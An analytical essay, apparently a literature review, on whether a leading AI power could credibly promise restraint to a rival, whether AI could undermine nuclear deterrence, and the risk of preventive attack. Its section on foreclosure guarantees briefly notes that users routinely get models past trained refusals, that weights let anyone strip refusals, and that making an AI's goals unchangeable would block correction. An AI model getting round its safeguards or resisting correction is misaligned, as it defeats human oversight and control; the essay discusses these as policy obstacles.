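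As an invented example, suppose a war would leave the leader 10 worse off, while crushing the rival later would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. The leader can now destroy something worth 5 as a gesture of restraint, and the rival will hold back if the gesture convinces it. A restrained leader would make the gesture because losing 5 is better than losing 10 in a war. But an aggressive leader would make it too, because it could then wait for its advantage, crush the rival and finish 95 ahead. The rival therefore can't tell from the gesture which kind of leader it faces.

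A bigger gesture doesn't help, because a restrained leader would refuse to make it long before an aggressive one would. A restrained leader would give up at most 10 to avoid a war in which it would lose 10. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 110, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance of gaining 100.

A state that intends to break a promise of restraint gains the most from having it believed. Signals of resolve are different, because a state that is bluffing about its willingness to fight has less reason to pay for mobilising troops than one that is willing to fight.

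Installment costs fail for the same reason. If the United States agreed to pay a large sum every year regardless of what it did, even an aggressive American government would pay it to be left alone while it grew stronger.

A public pledge constrains the leader if breaking it would bring a penalty. In the example, a penalty of 100 or more would make even an aggressive leader keep its word, so the rival could trust the pledge without knowing which kind of leader it faced. A penalty that large would be hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States came out ahead. Foreign governments punish one another mainly through later dealings, which a dominant state could do without. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since even a dominant country might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt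 it would be enough.

Reducible costs work the same way but don't depend on anyone's willingness to punish. The leader hands over something valuable and recovers it only by behaving well. In Quek's original example, a state builds bomb shelters and recovers part of the expense if it goes to war, because fewer of its people die. Patell and Guest reverse this, so that the leader recovers its payment by leaving the rival alone. They consider this one of the more promising signals, although the payment has to exceed what the leader could gain by attacking.

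### Taking the option away

The leader could try to make its own attack impossible, rather than just unattractive. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. If the rival believed the guarantee, it would have nothing left to fear from the leader. The United States could build AI systems that lack the abilities most useful for domination, such as designing radically new weapons or launching devastating cyberattacks. Or it could build systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them, even on the government's orders.

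Developers can't yet do either reliably. Users regularly get AI systems to do things the developers trained them to refuse. Dangerous abilities may also appear as a by-product of general competence, so a developer would have to find and remove them. Even a system without military skills could help scientists make discoveries that are later used in weapons, and a guarantee broad enough to prevent that would block much useful research.

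To check the guarantee, China would also need to know that the American systems it could see were harmless and that there were no others. Finding hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Inspecting known systems could reveal how to build them, which the United States would want to keep secret. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can also cheaply make it stop refusing harmful requests, so a system that passed inspection might not stay harmless.

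The guarantee would also have to hold for the next generation of AI. A harmless system could help build a dangerous successor unless it refused to work on any system without the same guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that this remedy is itself dangerous, because people may need to change an AI's goals to correct mistakes, and a technique for making its goals permanent could just as easily preserve bad ones.

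Foreclosure also conflicts with the purpose of the offer. A leader that could no longer harm the rival would need another way to make it accept inspections or close its AI projects. To keep its threat, the leader would need a guarantee that protected the rival only while it complied, and somebody would have to decide whether it was complying. If the leader decided, the rival would again be relying on the leader's good faith.

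### What a government could do now

Diplomacy is the easiest of the measures that need no technical breakthrough. Officials who meet regularly can explain what their government wants AI for, and repeated contact gives the rival new evidence as administrations change. It also lets the United States find out whether its assurances are working. But private assurances are easy to give, and nobody can verify the intentions behind them. American officials might not learn that they had failed to convince Beijing until it attacked.

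Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. The United States has already pledged such respect in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Chinese officials could read a published specification, but they couldn't see whether the Pentagon's AI followed it. Rules requiring audits and a public process for revisions would make it harder to change the specification secretly, at least if the government followed those rules.

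Limits built into the chips might be harder to evade. Researchers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would control what a chip can be used for, but they might take several more years to develop. The rival would have to verify that the mechanisms worked and that the leader had no stock of unrestricted chips.

One advantage of institutional checks is that much of the evidence for them is public. A president could appoint people with a record of caution about using force, and Congress could demand a larger say before any first strike. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might need no soldiers and last only a few hours, so a law with that wording might not cover it.

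Secrecy weakens these checks. The president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action begins, but Patell and Guest describe exceptions that could keep most members uninformed indefinitely. The Pentagon places its most sensitive weapons in "special access programs", and the defence secretary can restrict some of the reporting on them to a handful of lawmakers and staff. Congress could forbid such restrictions for weapons derived from AI. But China couldn't see whether the Pentagon obeyed the new law, and the law might itself convince Chinese officials that such weapons were coming.

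Patell and Guest hope that several of these measures together might be enough, though they don't claim that any one would be. Their hope seems reasonable if the measures fail for different reasons, but a president determined to use a decisive strategic advantage could probably replace the cautious officials, change the specification and invoke the secrecy rules in the same month.

### Deposits, locked weapons and automatic penalties

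Escrow would formalize the reducible cost. The United States would give valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it attacked. If it got them back on a fixed date, it could attack after that, so Patell and Guest look for something that could stay in escrow permanently and still be useful. Their best candidate is computing power. The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word.

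The host could count the chips, which makes this promise easier to verify than a claim about what an AI system would refuse to do. But the chips would be worth less as a deposit if the United States built many more at home, and any sum American politicians would agree to now might be trivial to a country made rich by AI. Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit as the American economy grows, or even using historical artefacts, which AI can't make more abundant. A dominant United States might also take the assets back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival together, before the host could destroy the assets, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

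In his 1980s book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed active shields, weapons that couldn't start a war because they would fire only if they detected an attack on their owner. The rival would have to confirm that this restriction worked, that the owner couldn't remove it, and that the owner had no large arsenal of ordinary weapons. Both sides would also have reason to deceive the shield, the owner by faking an attack on itself and the rival by hiding a real one. In negotiations over what should trigger the shield, each government would argue for criteria it secretly knew how to exploit.

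A simpler lock could disable a missile whenever it entered the rival's airspace, since a missile's location is easier to determine than who started a war. Nuclear powers already fit their weapons with locks that stop individual officers from firing them without authorisation, but the government can still fire them.

Under automatic degradation, the leader could still attack, but doing so would immediately weaken its own AI systems. Credible evidence of an American first strike might, for example, cut off the power to important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran similarly provided for United Nations sanctions to return after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. An automatic penalty makes a false alarm more harmful, and the rival might forge the evidence that triggers it. An emergency override would reduce that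 danger, but the leader could use it to escape the penalty, and could also build new systems outside the arrangement.

Patell and Guest call all three ideas speculative. They think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today and say it is far from obvious that it should. A government would accept one of these ideas only if it were already very afraid of being attacked.

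### How certain the rival is

According to Patell and Guest, a believable promise looks very difficult to make if the rival is very confident that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and will want to use it to threaten the rival's survival. Such a promise may need technical breakthroughs as well as a large political effort. If the rival seriously doubts either the advantage or the intent, weaker measures could be enough.

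As in the worked example, a rival that doubts the leader's advantage will arrive can accept a less reliable promise. It might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise would only have to last until then.

There is some evidence of such doubts in China. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States appear sceptical about large language models, the technology behind today's leading systems. But IAPS also expects China to monitor American AI closely, and doubts that American projects are secure enough to prevent this. Good espionage might let China verify some American promises without American permission, and it would also show China when the United States was about to gain its advantage.

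Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". They say Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that its superintelligence was for peaceful purposes only. They defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the idea that states will deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

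Hendrycks and Khoja's example involves a promise with nothing to back it up, which Patell and Guest also consider inadequate. Hendrycks and Khoja don't examine deposits, locked weapons or other ways of making the leader worse off if it breaks a promise, so they haven't shown that these would fail. Their argument is stronger for a state that already has sole control of superintelligence, and Patell and Guest are nearly as pessimistic about that case. The main disagreement is over the years before that, when the rival is still unsure what is coming.

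Hendrycks and Khoja also see a role for agreements. They expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections, which would make enforceable limits possible. They also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. The rival could then damage the leader's data centres if the leader broke the agreement, so it wouldn't have to trust anyone, provided it noticed the breach in time.

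In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), an essay for the research organisation RAND, Michael Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He relies more on resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities and keeping the ability to retaliate.

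This makes sense if he is right that superintelligence will arrive through many small and uneven steps, because the leader would then never become so strong that ordinary penalties stopped mattering. If he is wrong, hardening American data centres would take away the means of enforcement that Hendrycks and Khoja want to preserve. A promise to leave China's AI projects alone would also be worth little to China if it had fallen far behind.

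*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, also emphasises resilience. It argues that the United States should be able to withstand attacks on its AI industry and counter an adversary's new AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it. The strategy protects the United States whether or not anyone believes US promises, but resilience alone gives a weaker China no new reason to expect good treatment.

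Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use the word "restraint" in another sense in *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more attention to the economy. They don't regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat, and they think the United States could adopt less punitive trade policies. Such a policy might reassure China by leaving it less cut off. But a later president could reverse it, and they don't offer it as a guarantee to a weaker rival.

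### Giving the rival a stake beforehand

If promises about the future are hard to believe, the leader could give the rival something before gaining its advantage. Proposals usually begin with benefit-sharing, in which the leader offers money, medicines or access to its AI in exchange for limits on the rival's AI projects. How well such a deal protects the rival depends on what the rival would still have if the leader broke the agreement.

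If the leader broke the agreement, the rival would keep the power stations it had built, the medicines it had learned to make and the money already in its own banks. It would also keep any chips already delivered, any copy it had of an AI model's weights, and its own laboratories if it had paused them without dismantling them. It would lose future payments and access to AI running in American data centres, which the leader could switch off. The benefits that would survive a broken agreement are largely those that make the rival more powerful, so the leader would be least willing to provide them.

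A more elaborate plan would put the technology under several governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from a research organisation, includes a draft treaty. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder's leadership would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before the weights could be decrypted.

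These arrangements would give America's allies real power if Washington tried to seize the project, but China would get much less. It could join by buying shares, but Forethought doesn't make it a founder because it assumes the United States would refuse. If China stayed outside and stopped training the most advanced models, it would receive restricted access to the project's AI, a commitment that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty, and part of the 10 per cent of shares reserved for countries in good standing. Half of that 10 per cent is divided equally among countries and half by population, so China's part would be a little under 1 per cent of the whole project.

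Buying more shares wouldn't give China a veto. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent, which together is just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions, including whether a country remains in good standing. If the founders agreed among themselves, they could withdraw China's benefits without breaking the treaty. China's protection would depend on Japan, Germany or the Netherlands objecting to an American attempt at domination. This offers some protection, but several of the founders are American allies that also worry about China.

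Drexler, who proposed active shields, wants to give the rival security of its own. *Coercive Cooperation* argues that AI could design and mass-produce defensive weapons, and ways to verify them, until neither side could successfully attack the other. A government that saw this possibility first would press its opponent to accept it, mainly by warning where an arms race leads. Like Schelling, Drexler distinguishes such warnings from threats, which commit a state to punish someone even though doing so would hurt it too. Both countries would move towards defence in small steps, using factories and expertise from the arms race.

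Drexler illustrates the choice with a table of payoffs. Mutual cooperation is worth 95 to each side. If only one side seeks domination, it gains 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek it, each faces a gamble between those extremes. He thinks well-informed governments that trusted each other would cooperate. But by his figures, a government does slightly better by seeking domination if its opponent cooperates, and is certain to lose by cooperating if its opponent seeks domination. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* finds a similar problem in a simple model of the race between the United States and China, where mutual cooperation produces the most growth but a single round of play ends in mutual sabotage.

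The temptation to cheat in Drexler's table is small, however. Cheating gains 5 points and risks losing about 200, so a 2.5 per cent chance of failure is enough to cancel the gain. He acknowledges that his figures count material welfare and may undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an enemy. More importantly, the risk of failure is real only if the other side can detect cheating and defend itself in time.

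If that worked, the rival would still have working defences if the leader broke its promise, which makes this a better answer than any of the other proposals. But it depends on AI making defence much stronger than attack. Drexler argues that this is feasible, but nobody has demonstrated it. Both sides would also have to agree on which weapons are defensive. Missile defences protect a country's cities, but they could also let it attack without fear of retaliation.

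A cut-off rival would have trouble building such defences. If the leader supplied finished systems, China would have to search them for hidden weaknesses that an AI more capable than its own might have planted. Receiving the chips and designing the defences itself would be safer for China, but the United States would have to relax its export controls to allow this.

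## Whether AI superiority could overcome a nuclear deterrent

In the worked example, a leader with a decisive strategic advantage could leave the rival with nothing, but only if the rival could no longer destroy the leader's cities. A rival that still could, however poor, could refuse terms that threatened its survival, because forcing it to accept them would risk more than they were worth to the leader. How much the leader could demand of China or Russia therefore depends largely on whether AI could take away their ability to retaliate.

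A country's second-strike capability is its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025 that AI would probably not destroy this capability. In a March 2026 interview the two gave to 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that as long as both sides can retaliate, the "balance of nerves" matters more than the balance of power, and the side that cares more about the outcome has an advantage. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Yet the United States has little ability to make Russia or North Korea give way on matters they consider vital.

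Goldstein and Salib, in a 2025 commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, write that the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world" if advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. If AI threatens deterrence, they expect countries to take serious risks to preserve their ability to retaliate. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), writing about the use of AI in nuclear forces, also thinks its effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities.

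### What the leader would have to do at once

Nuclear powers protect their weapons by hiding, moving and hardening them. The United States has missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China also move some of their missiles around on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Lalwani listed three ways to defeat such forces. The country leading in AI could destroy every weapon in a single attack, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival launched.

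Disabling the networks might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders.

Destroying the weapons requires extremely high reliability. Suppose the rival has ten submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the leader has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the leader has about a 90 per cent chance of destroying all the submarines, but only about a one-in-three chance of destroying everything. It would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each target to have about a 90 per cent chance of destroying everything. In practice, the chances would be partly linked, because a method that found one launcher would probably find many, and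 a decoy that worked once might work everywhere.

Missile defence would let an attacker miss a few weapons in a first strike, but not many. By Winter-Levy's figures, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If one escaped and launched them all, a defence that stopped 99 per cent would still let two through.

Strategists disagree about how much it would matter if a country could destroy most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear weapons. In the traditional academic view, destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons achieves little, because the remaining 10 per cent would devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If a rival believed that the leading AI power could limit its own losses to that extent, that power's threats would carry more weight, even if it couldn't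 destroy every weapon. Better technology can't settle how much damage a government would accept, because that is a political judgement.

### The case that a short lead would be enough

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance, and that a few months could be decisive if AI systems improved one another very quickly. He expects better sensors and analysis to find mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Huge numbers of tiny drones could enter a rival's territory to find and sabotage its nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He also expects weapons that nobody has yet imagined, and suggests that the first superintelligent systems might shut down older militaries by hacking them, before the leader had deployed much new hardware.

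He says little about how long this would take to build and test, and his evidence from existing weapons is thin. He cites Iran's attack on Israel, in which Israel and its partners intercepted 99 per cent of about 300 missiles. By that figure, about three got through, which Israel could withstand because they carried conventional warheads. Three nuclear warheads could have destroyed its largest cities.

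*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives a more detailed version of the argument. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a disarming strike has been out of reach mainly because it costs too much, not because it is physically impossible. The country ahead in AI would have to prevent its rival from launching on warning of an attack, destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any surviving missiles. Its leaders would also have to overcome their reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could weaken that reluctance by reducing deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands.

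He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. The leading country could then afford constellations of radar satellites, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The United States has begun some of this work. It plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028, and its Golden Dome programme is meant to put interceptors in space.

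Pimpale illustrates the change with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. At those prices the attacker can always outbuild the defender. He then supposes that AI lowers the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, which reverses the advantage. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and the tenfold reduction he forecasts would only make the interceptor cost as much as the missile. A much richer leader might still win that contest, but it would have to outspend its rival.

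Pimpale's evidence for the savings also doesn't fully support the forecast. At the two American rocket companies he examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and sales and administration for another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI eliminated all of these costs, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For costs to fall tenfold, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of manufacturing. Pimpale gives some reasons to expect large savings there. Many components are expensive because of the design and testing behind them, and military products have extra paperwork and security costs.

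The forecast also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. A rival three years behind in AI might achieve similar savings three years later. Export controls that cut it off from chips could prevent those savings, and so could eventually affect the nuclear balance as well as the economic one.

### What the rival could do in response

A nuclear power that saw these projects under way would try to protect its weapons, and many of the available measures are cheap. Winter-Levy and Lalwani see this as a central reason to expect deterrence to survive. A rival that keeps its second strike secure can deter the leader without matching its AI, as long as the leader is unsure that an attack would work.

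Submarines are the hardest targets because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, and seawater blocks radar and most other ways of detecting them. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, but the leader would need a huge number of sensors, some in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also use decoys, jam the sensors, or keep its submarines close to home, where its own forces could protect them. Winter-Levy cited an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

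Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI is good at finding patterns in large amounts of data. But a rival could cover roads with netting, build vehicles that look like launchers, or move the real ones faster. None of these measures requires advanced chips, so even a rival cut off from the supply could take them.

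Missile defence is expensive because decoys usually cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentioned an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and would stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop weapons such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing to travel thousands of miles underwater.

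Winter-Levy finds cyberattack the hardest route to assess. Nuclear command networks almost certainly have weaknesses, and AI might find them. He thinks a successful intrusion would most plausibly delay the rival's response while other weapons attacked its nuclear forces. But the attacker could not test its methods on the real networks without risking discovery, and the rival might interpret a discovered intrusion as the start of a nuclear attack.

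AI might also improve concealment. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI could make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine". This would help a rival with competent AI more than one that had fallen far behind, which would have to rely on netting and dummy trucks.

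Fearon, the political scientist behind the bargaining model, wrote an essay on nuclear weapons for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that Jim Mitre and colleagues edited for RAND. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find submarines and launchers or to build a leak-proof defence, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. He also doubts that brilliant ideas can avoid the delays of procurement and production.

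Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone can judge whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They suggest that guessing might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Their warning is a good reason not to rule out the possibility, but it isn't evidence that an attempt would succeed, and a government couldn't use it to determine when the danger has arrived.

Writing in February 2026, Patell and Guest cite then-unpublished work by Coates on the conditions for a decisive strategic advantage. To gain one, a state would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to an acceptable level, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. According to Patell and Guest, Coates concludes that even a country with a monopoly on powerful AI would be unlikely to meet them.

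### How long it would take

All of these judgements depend on timing. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress gives the leader a usable advantage with how fast the rival adapts. If the leader is faster, the rival's weapons are vulnerable for a period. This could happen because AI improves suddenly or because the rival's bureaucracy is slow.

The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines is a partial precedent for overcoming a nuclear deterrent. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the Navy was much better at tracking them than most people realised. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. But the United States never came close to being able to destroy all Soviet nuclear forces at once.

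The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that past technology advanced slowly enough for rivals to secure their forces in time. It says American leaders would have been strongly tempted to strike if the United States had finished an intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The essay predicts that AI-run military research will create similar gaps, and perhaps much larger ones.

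New research does not immediately produce new forces. Missile defences take years to build, and the rival would see the satellites, sensors and factories going up. Better software is harder to notice. If the United States used AI to extract more from data it already had, China might not know that its launchers had become easier to find. This is probably the most plausible way for a nuclear power to be caught unprepared, but China's submarines would still be at sea, and the United States would still need enough weapons in place to hit everything it had found.

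Somebody would also have to decide to use the new capability. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system listed the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent confidence. The president could not test the list without starting a war. If the president relied on it and it was wrong, the United States might lose several cities.

On this evidence, a steady lead of a year or two looks too short to disarm Russia or China. Aschenbrenner's conclusion requires either a very sudden leap in AI and manufacturing or a long building programme that the rival fails to counter. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a sudden leap could change their conclusion, and they want governments to prepare for one even if it seems unlikely. North Korea would be easier to disarm than Russia or China because it has far fewer weapons.

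### What different leaders could demand

"AI superiority" could mean the power to disarm a rival, the power to outgrow it economically, or only a temporary lead. The leading country could enforce very different terms in each case.

A leading country able to disarm its rival could demand almost anything that inspectors could check, including that the rival close its AI projects, surrender its chips and dismantle its nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks such a country could credibly threaten to win almost any war and might never need to fight one.

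The rival would first have to believe that its own weapons would fail, though, and the leading country, like Japan in 1904, might be unable to prove its strength without revealing its methods. Governing a defeated country would be harder still. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed to impose its political preferences in either. A country with this much power might close every data centre in China and still be unable to install a lasting government.

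Economic superiority gives much less control. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach tens of per cent a year. If two economies started out equal, and the leader's grew by 30 per cent a year for a decade while the rival's grew by 5 per cent, the leader's would end up about eight and a half times as large. The gap between the American and Russian economies today is larger than that, and it hasn't let Washington dictate terms to Moscow.

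A much richer leader could still set the terms on which it traded, shared medicines or sold access to its AI. It could offer these benefits on condition that the rival followed safety rules, and withdraw them if it didn't. The rival's nuclear weapons would protect its government and territory, but they would be little help here, since nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over the price of AI services. Amodei's entente relies mainly on this kind of pressure. Such pressure might persuade China to accept limits on particular uses of AI, but if Beijing thought it needed its leading AI projects to survive, it could refuse to close them and accept being poorer.

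The rival would also have to consider what the leader might do with its wealth. In Pimpale's forecast, cheap research and production let a country acquire the ability to disarm its opponent. China might tolerate an America eight times richer but still be alarmed by what America was building with the money.

A country with a temporary lead could enforce its demands only until the rival caught up. Rendall and colleagues note the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. The terms most likely to last would be those both countries still wanted afterwards, such as a ban on AI control of nuclear launches or an agreement to report dangerous accidents. The leader could also demand something the rival couldn't easily undo, such as destroying a stock of chips, but a rival that expected to catch up soon would have good reason to stall.

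A temporary ability to disarm the rival would be more dangerous than a lasting one, because both sides would know that the leader had to use it or lose it. A leader that expected its advantage to last could wait and negotiate.

### Acting on an advantage that never arrives

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the Perry World House collection that if a state believed another was close to developing AI that could instantly neutralise its nuclear deterrent, the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming, even on incomplete information. He calls this preemptive war, though it would be a preventive attack. He points out that the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of work on strategy, diplomacy and contact between the two militaries, whereas AI could change the situation within weeks or months.

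This worry predates today's AI systems. RAND held workshops with experts on nuclear security and AI, and the resulting report warned that if AI made one country better at targeting another's nuclear weapons, the threatened country might seriously reconsider whether to build more weapons or even attack first (Government Executive, 2018).

The rival usually has a better choice than attacking. It can build more launchers, spread them out and add decoys, which makes an early attack less attractive. The worked example left out this option and allowed the rival only to fight or wait for terms. But Pimpale expects a frightened rival also to rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack, and Winter-Levy worries that it might let lower-ranking officers decide when to fire. Both steps would make the rival harder to disarm and an accidental war more likely.

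The rival may also attack on much weaker evidence than the leader would need. A sane leader would launch a disarming strike only if it were almost certain of success, but the rival has to decide much earlier. Under the worked example's assumptions, the rival attacked once it put the chance of the shift above one third. A government that put the chance at 40 per cent would therefore go to war even though it thought the advantage it feared would probably never appear.

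## Whether an early attack could stop the leader

In the worked example, the rival had a 40 per cent chance of success if it attacked early. If that chance fell to 25 per cent, attacking would be worth 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.1, the same as waiting, and the rival would have no reason to go to war. Its decision therefore depends heavily on how much damage it could do to the leader's AI projects and how long the damage would last. Writers who agree that a rival would want to strike still disagree about whether a strike would work.

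### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the original case for MAIM, predicting that states will sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. They think MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, and they want governments to keep it stable.

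They expect a rival to start by spying on the leader to learn what it is building. The rival could then sabotage the project in secret, openly launch cyberattacks against data centres or their power supply, and finally attack the sites physically. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

They also argue that the leader couldn't easily protect itself. Large data centres above ground are exposed to modern missiles, and burying them would take several times as long as ordinary construction and cost far more. The rival could interfere during construction, recruit insiders, or threaten something else the leader valued. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that China "would not sit idle" while the United States built superintelligence and prepared to dictate terms to China.

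Under mutual assured destruction, a nuclear power with submarines at sea can wait until the other side has fired, but under MAIM, a rival that relies on sabotage has to act before the leader finishes building its AI, or it may lose the ability to act. MAIM is therefore a threat of preventive attack, and the leader may doubt that any government would start a conflict over a danger that hasn't appeared yet.

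### Why believing in superintelligence makes an attack rational

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar prediction from the premises of people who want the United States to race. These premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't argue for the premises, but they point out that a Chinese government that believed them would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to China's existence, and might rationally risk a war to stop it.

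Katzke and Futerman expect a smaller attack than all-out nuclear war, because such a war would be as bad for China as American superintelligence. China might judge that the United States, which also wants to avoid nuclear war, would keep its response limited. An attack without nuclear weapons might look safer still, and they think this makes such an attack more likely.

They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not have noticed what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but an effort of that size would show up in its energy use, its supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, which would require a very close race and leave the United States no spare time for safety work.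 By this reasoning, the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants would provoke an attack.

Katzke and Futerman think the two countries can still escape the race, because they face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather not race if the other doesn't, and races only because it fears the other will. Their illustrative payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival refrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
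| Leader refrains | 10 each | Leader 0, rival 2 |
| Leader races | Leader 2, rival 0 | 1 each |

Suppose the leader thinks the rival will refrain with probability *q*. Refraining is worth 10*q* to the leader, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Refraining is better whenever *q* is above one-ninth, so the leader would need only about 11 per cent confidence that the rival will refrain. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections that are far from perfect could still support an agreement.

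In another example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races. If inspections could reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent, the United States would do better to stop.

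The conclusion depends on the figure of 2 for racing alone, which is low because Katzke and Futerman expect the winner to face a war, an AI it can't control, or a dangerous concentration of power at home. A government that expected to avoid all three might value victory at 12. Racing would then be better whatever the other side did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) uses that model and finds that incentives will favour acceleration until a shared understanding of the dangers lets countries coordinate.

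The table also assumes that both sides can race. A fully cut-off rival can't, so it can't offer to stop racing in exchange for the leader's restraint. It can only wait or attack, and it gives the leader a reason to hold back only if its attack would harm the leader.

### Estimates of the danger

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios for how the pressure to attack could lead to war, and concludes that the probability is low in absolute terms. Patell and Guest treat this as one of the lower estimates. The paper also finds that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop another state from getting one. One plausible reason is that a state with a monopoly knows what it has and what it could lose, whereas a rival acting earlier has to guess.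 If the finding is right, the rival may have more reason than the leader to fear a first strike.

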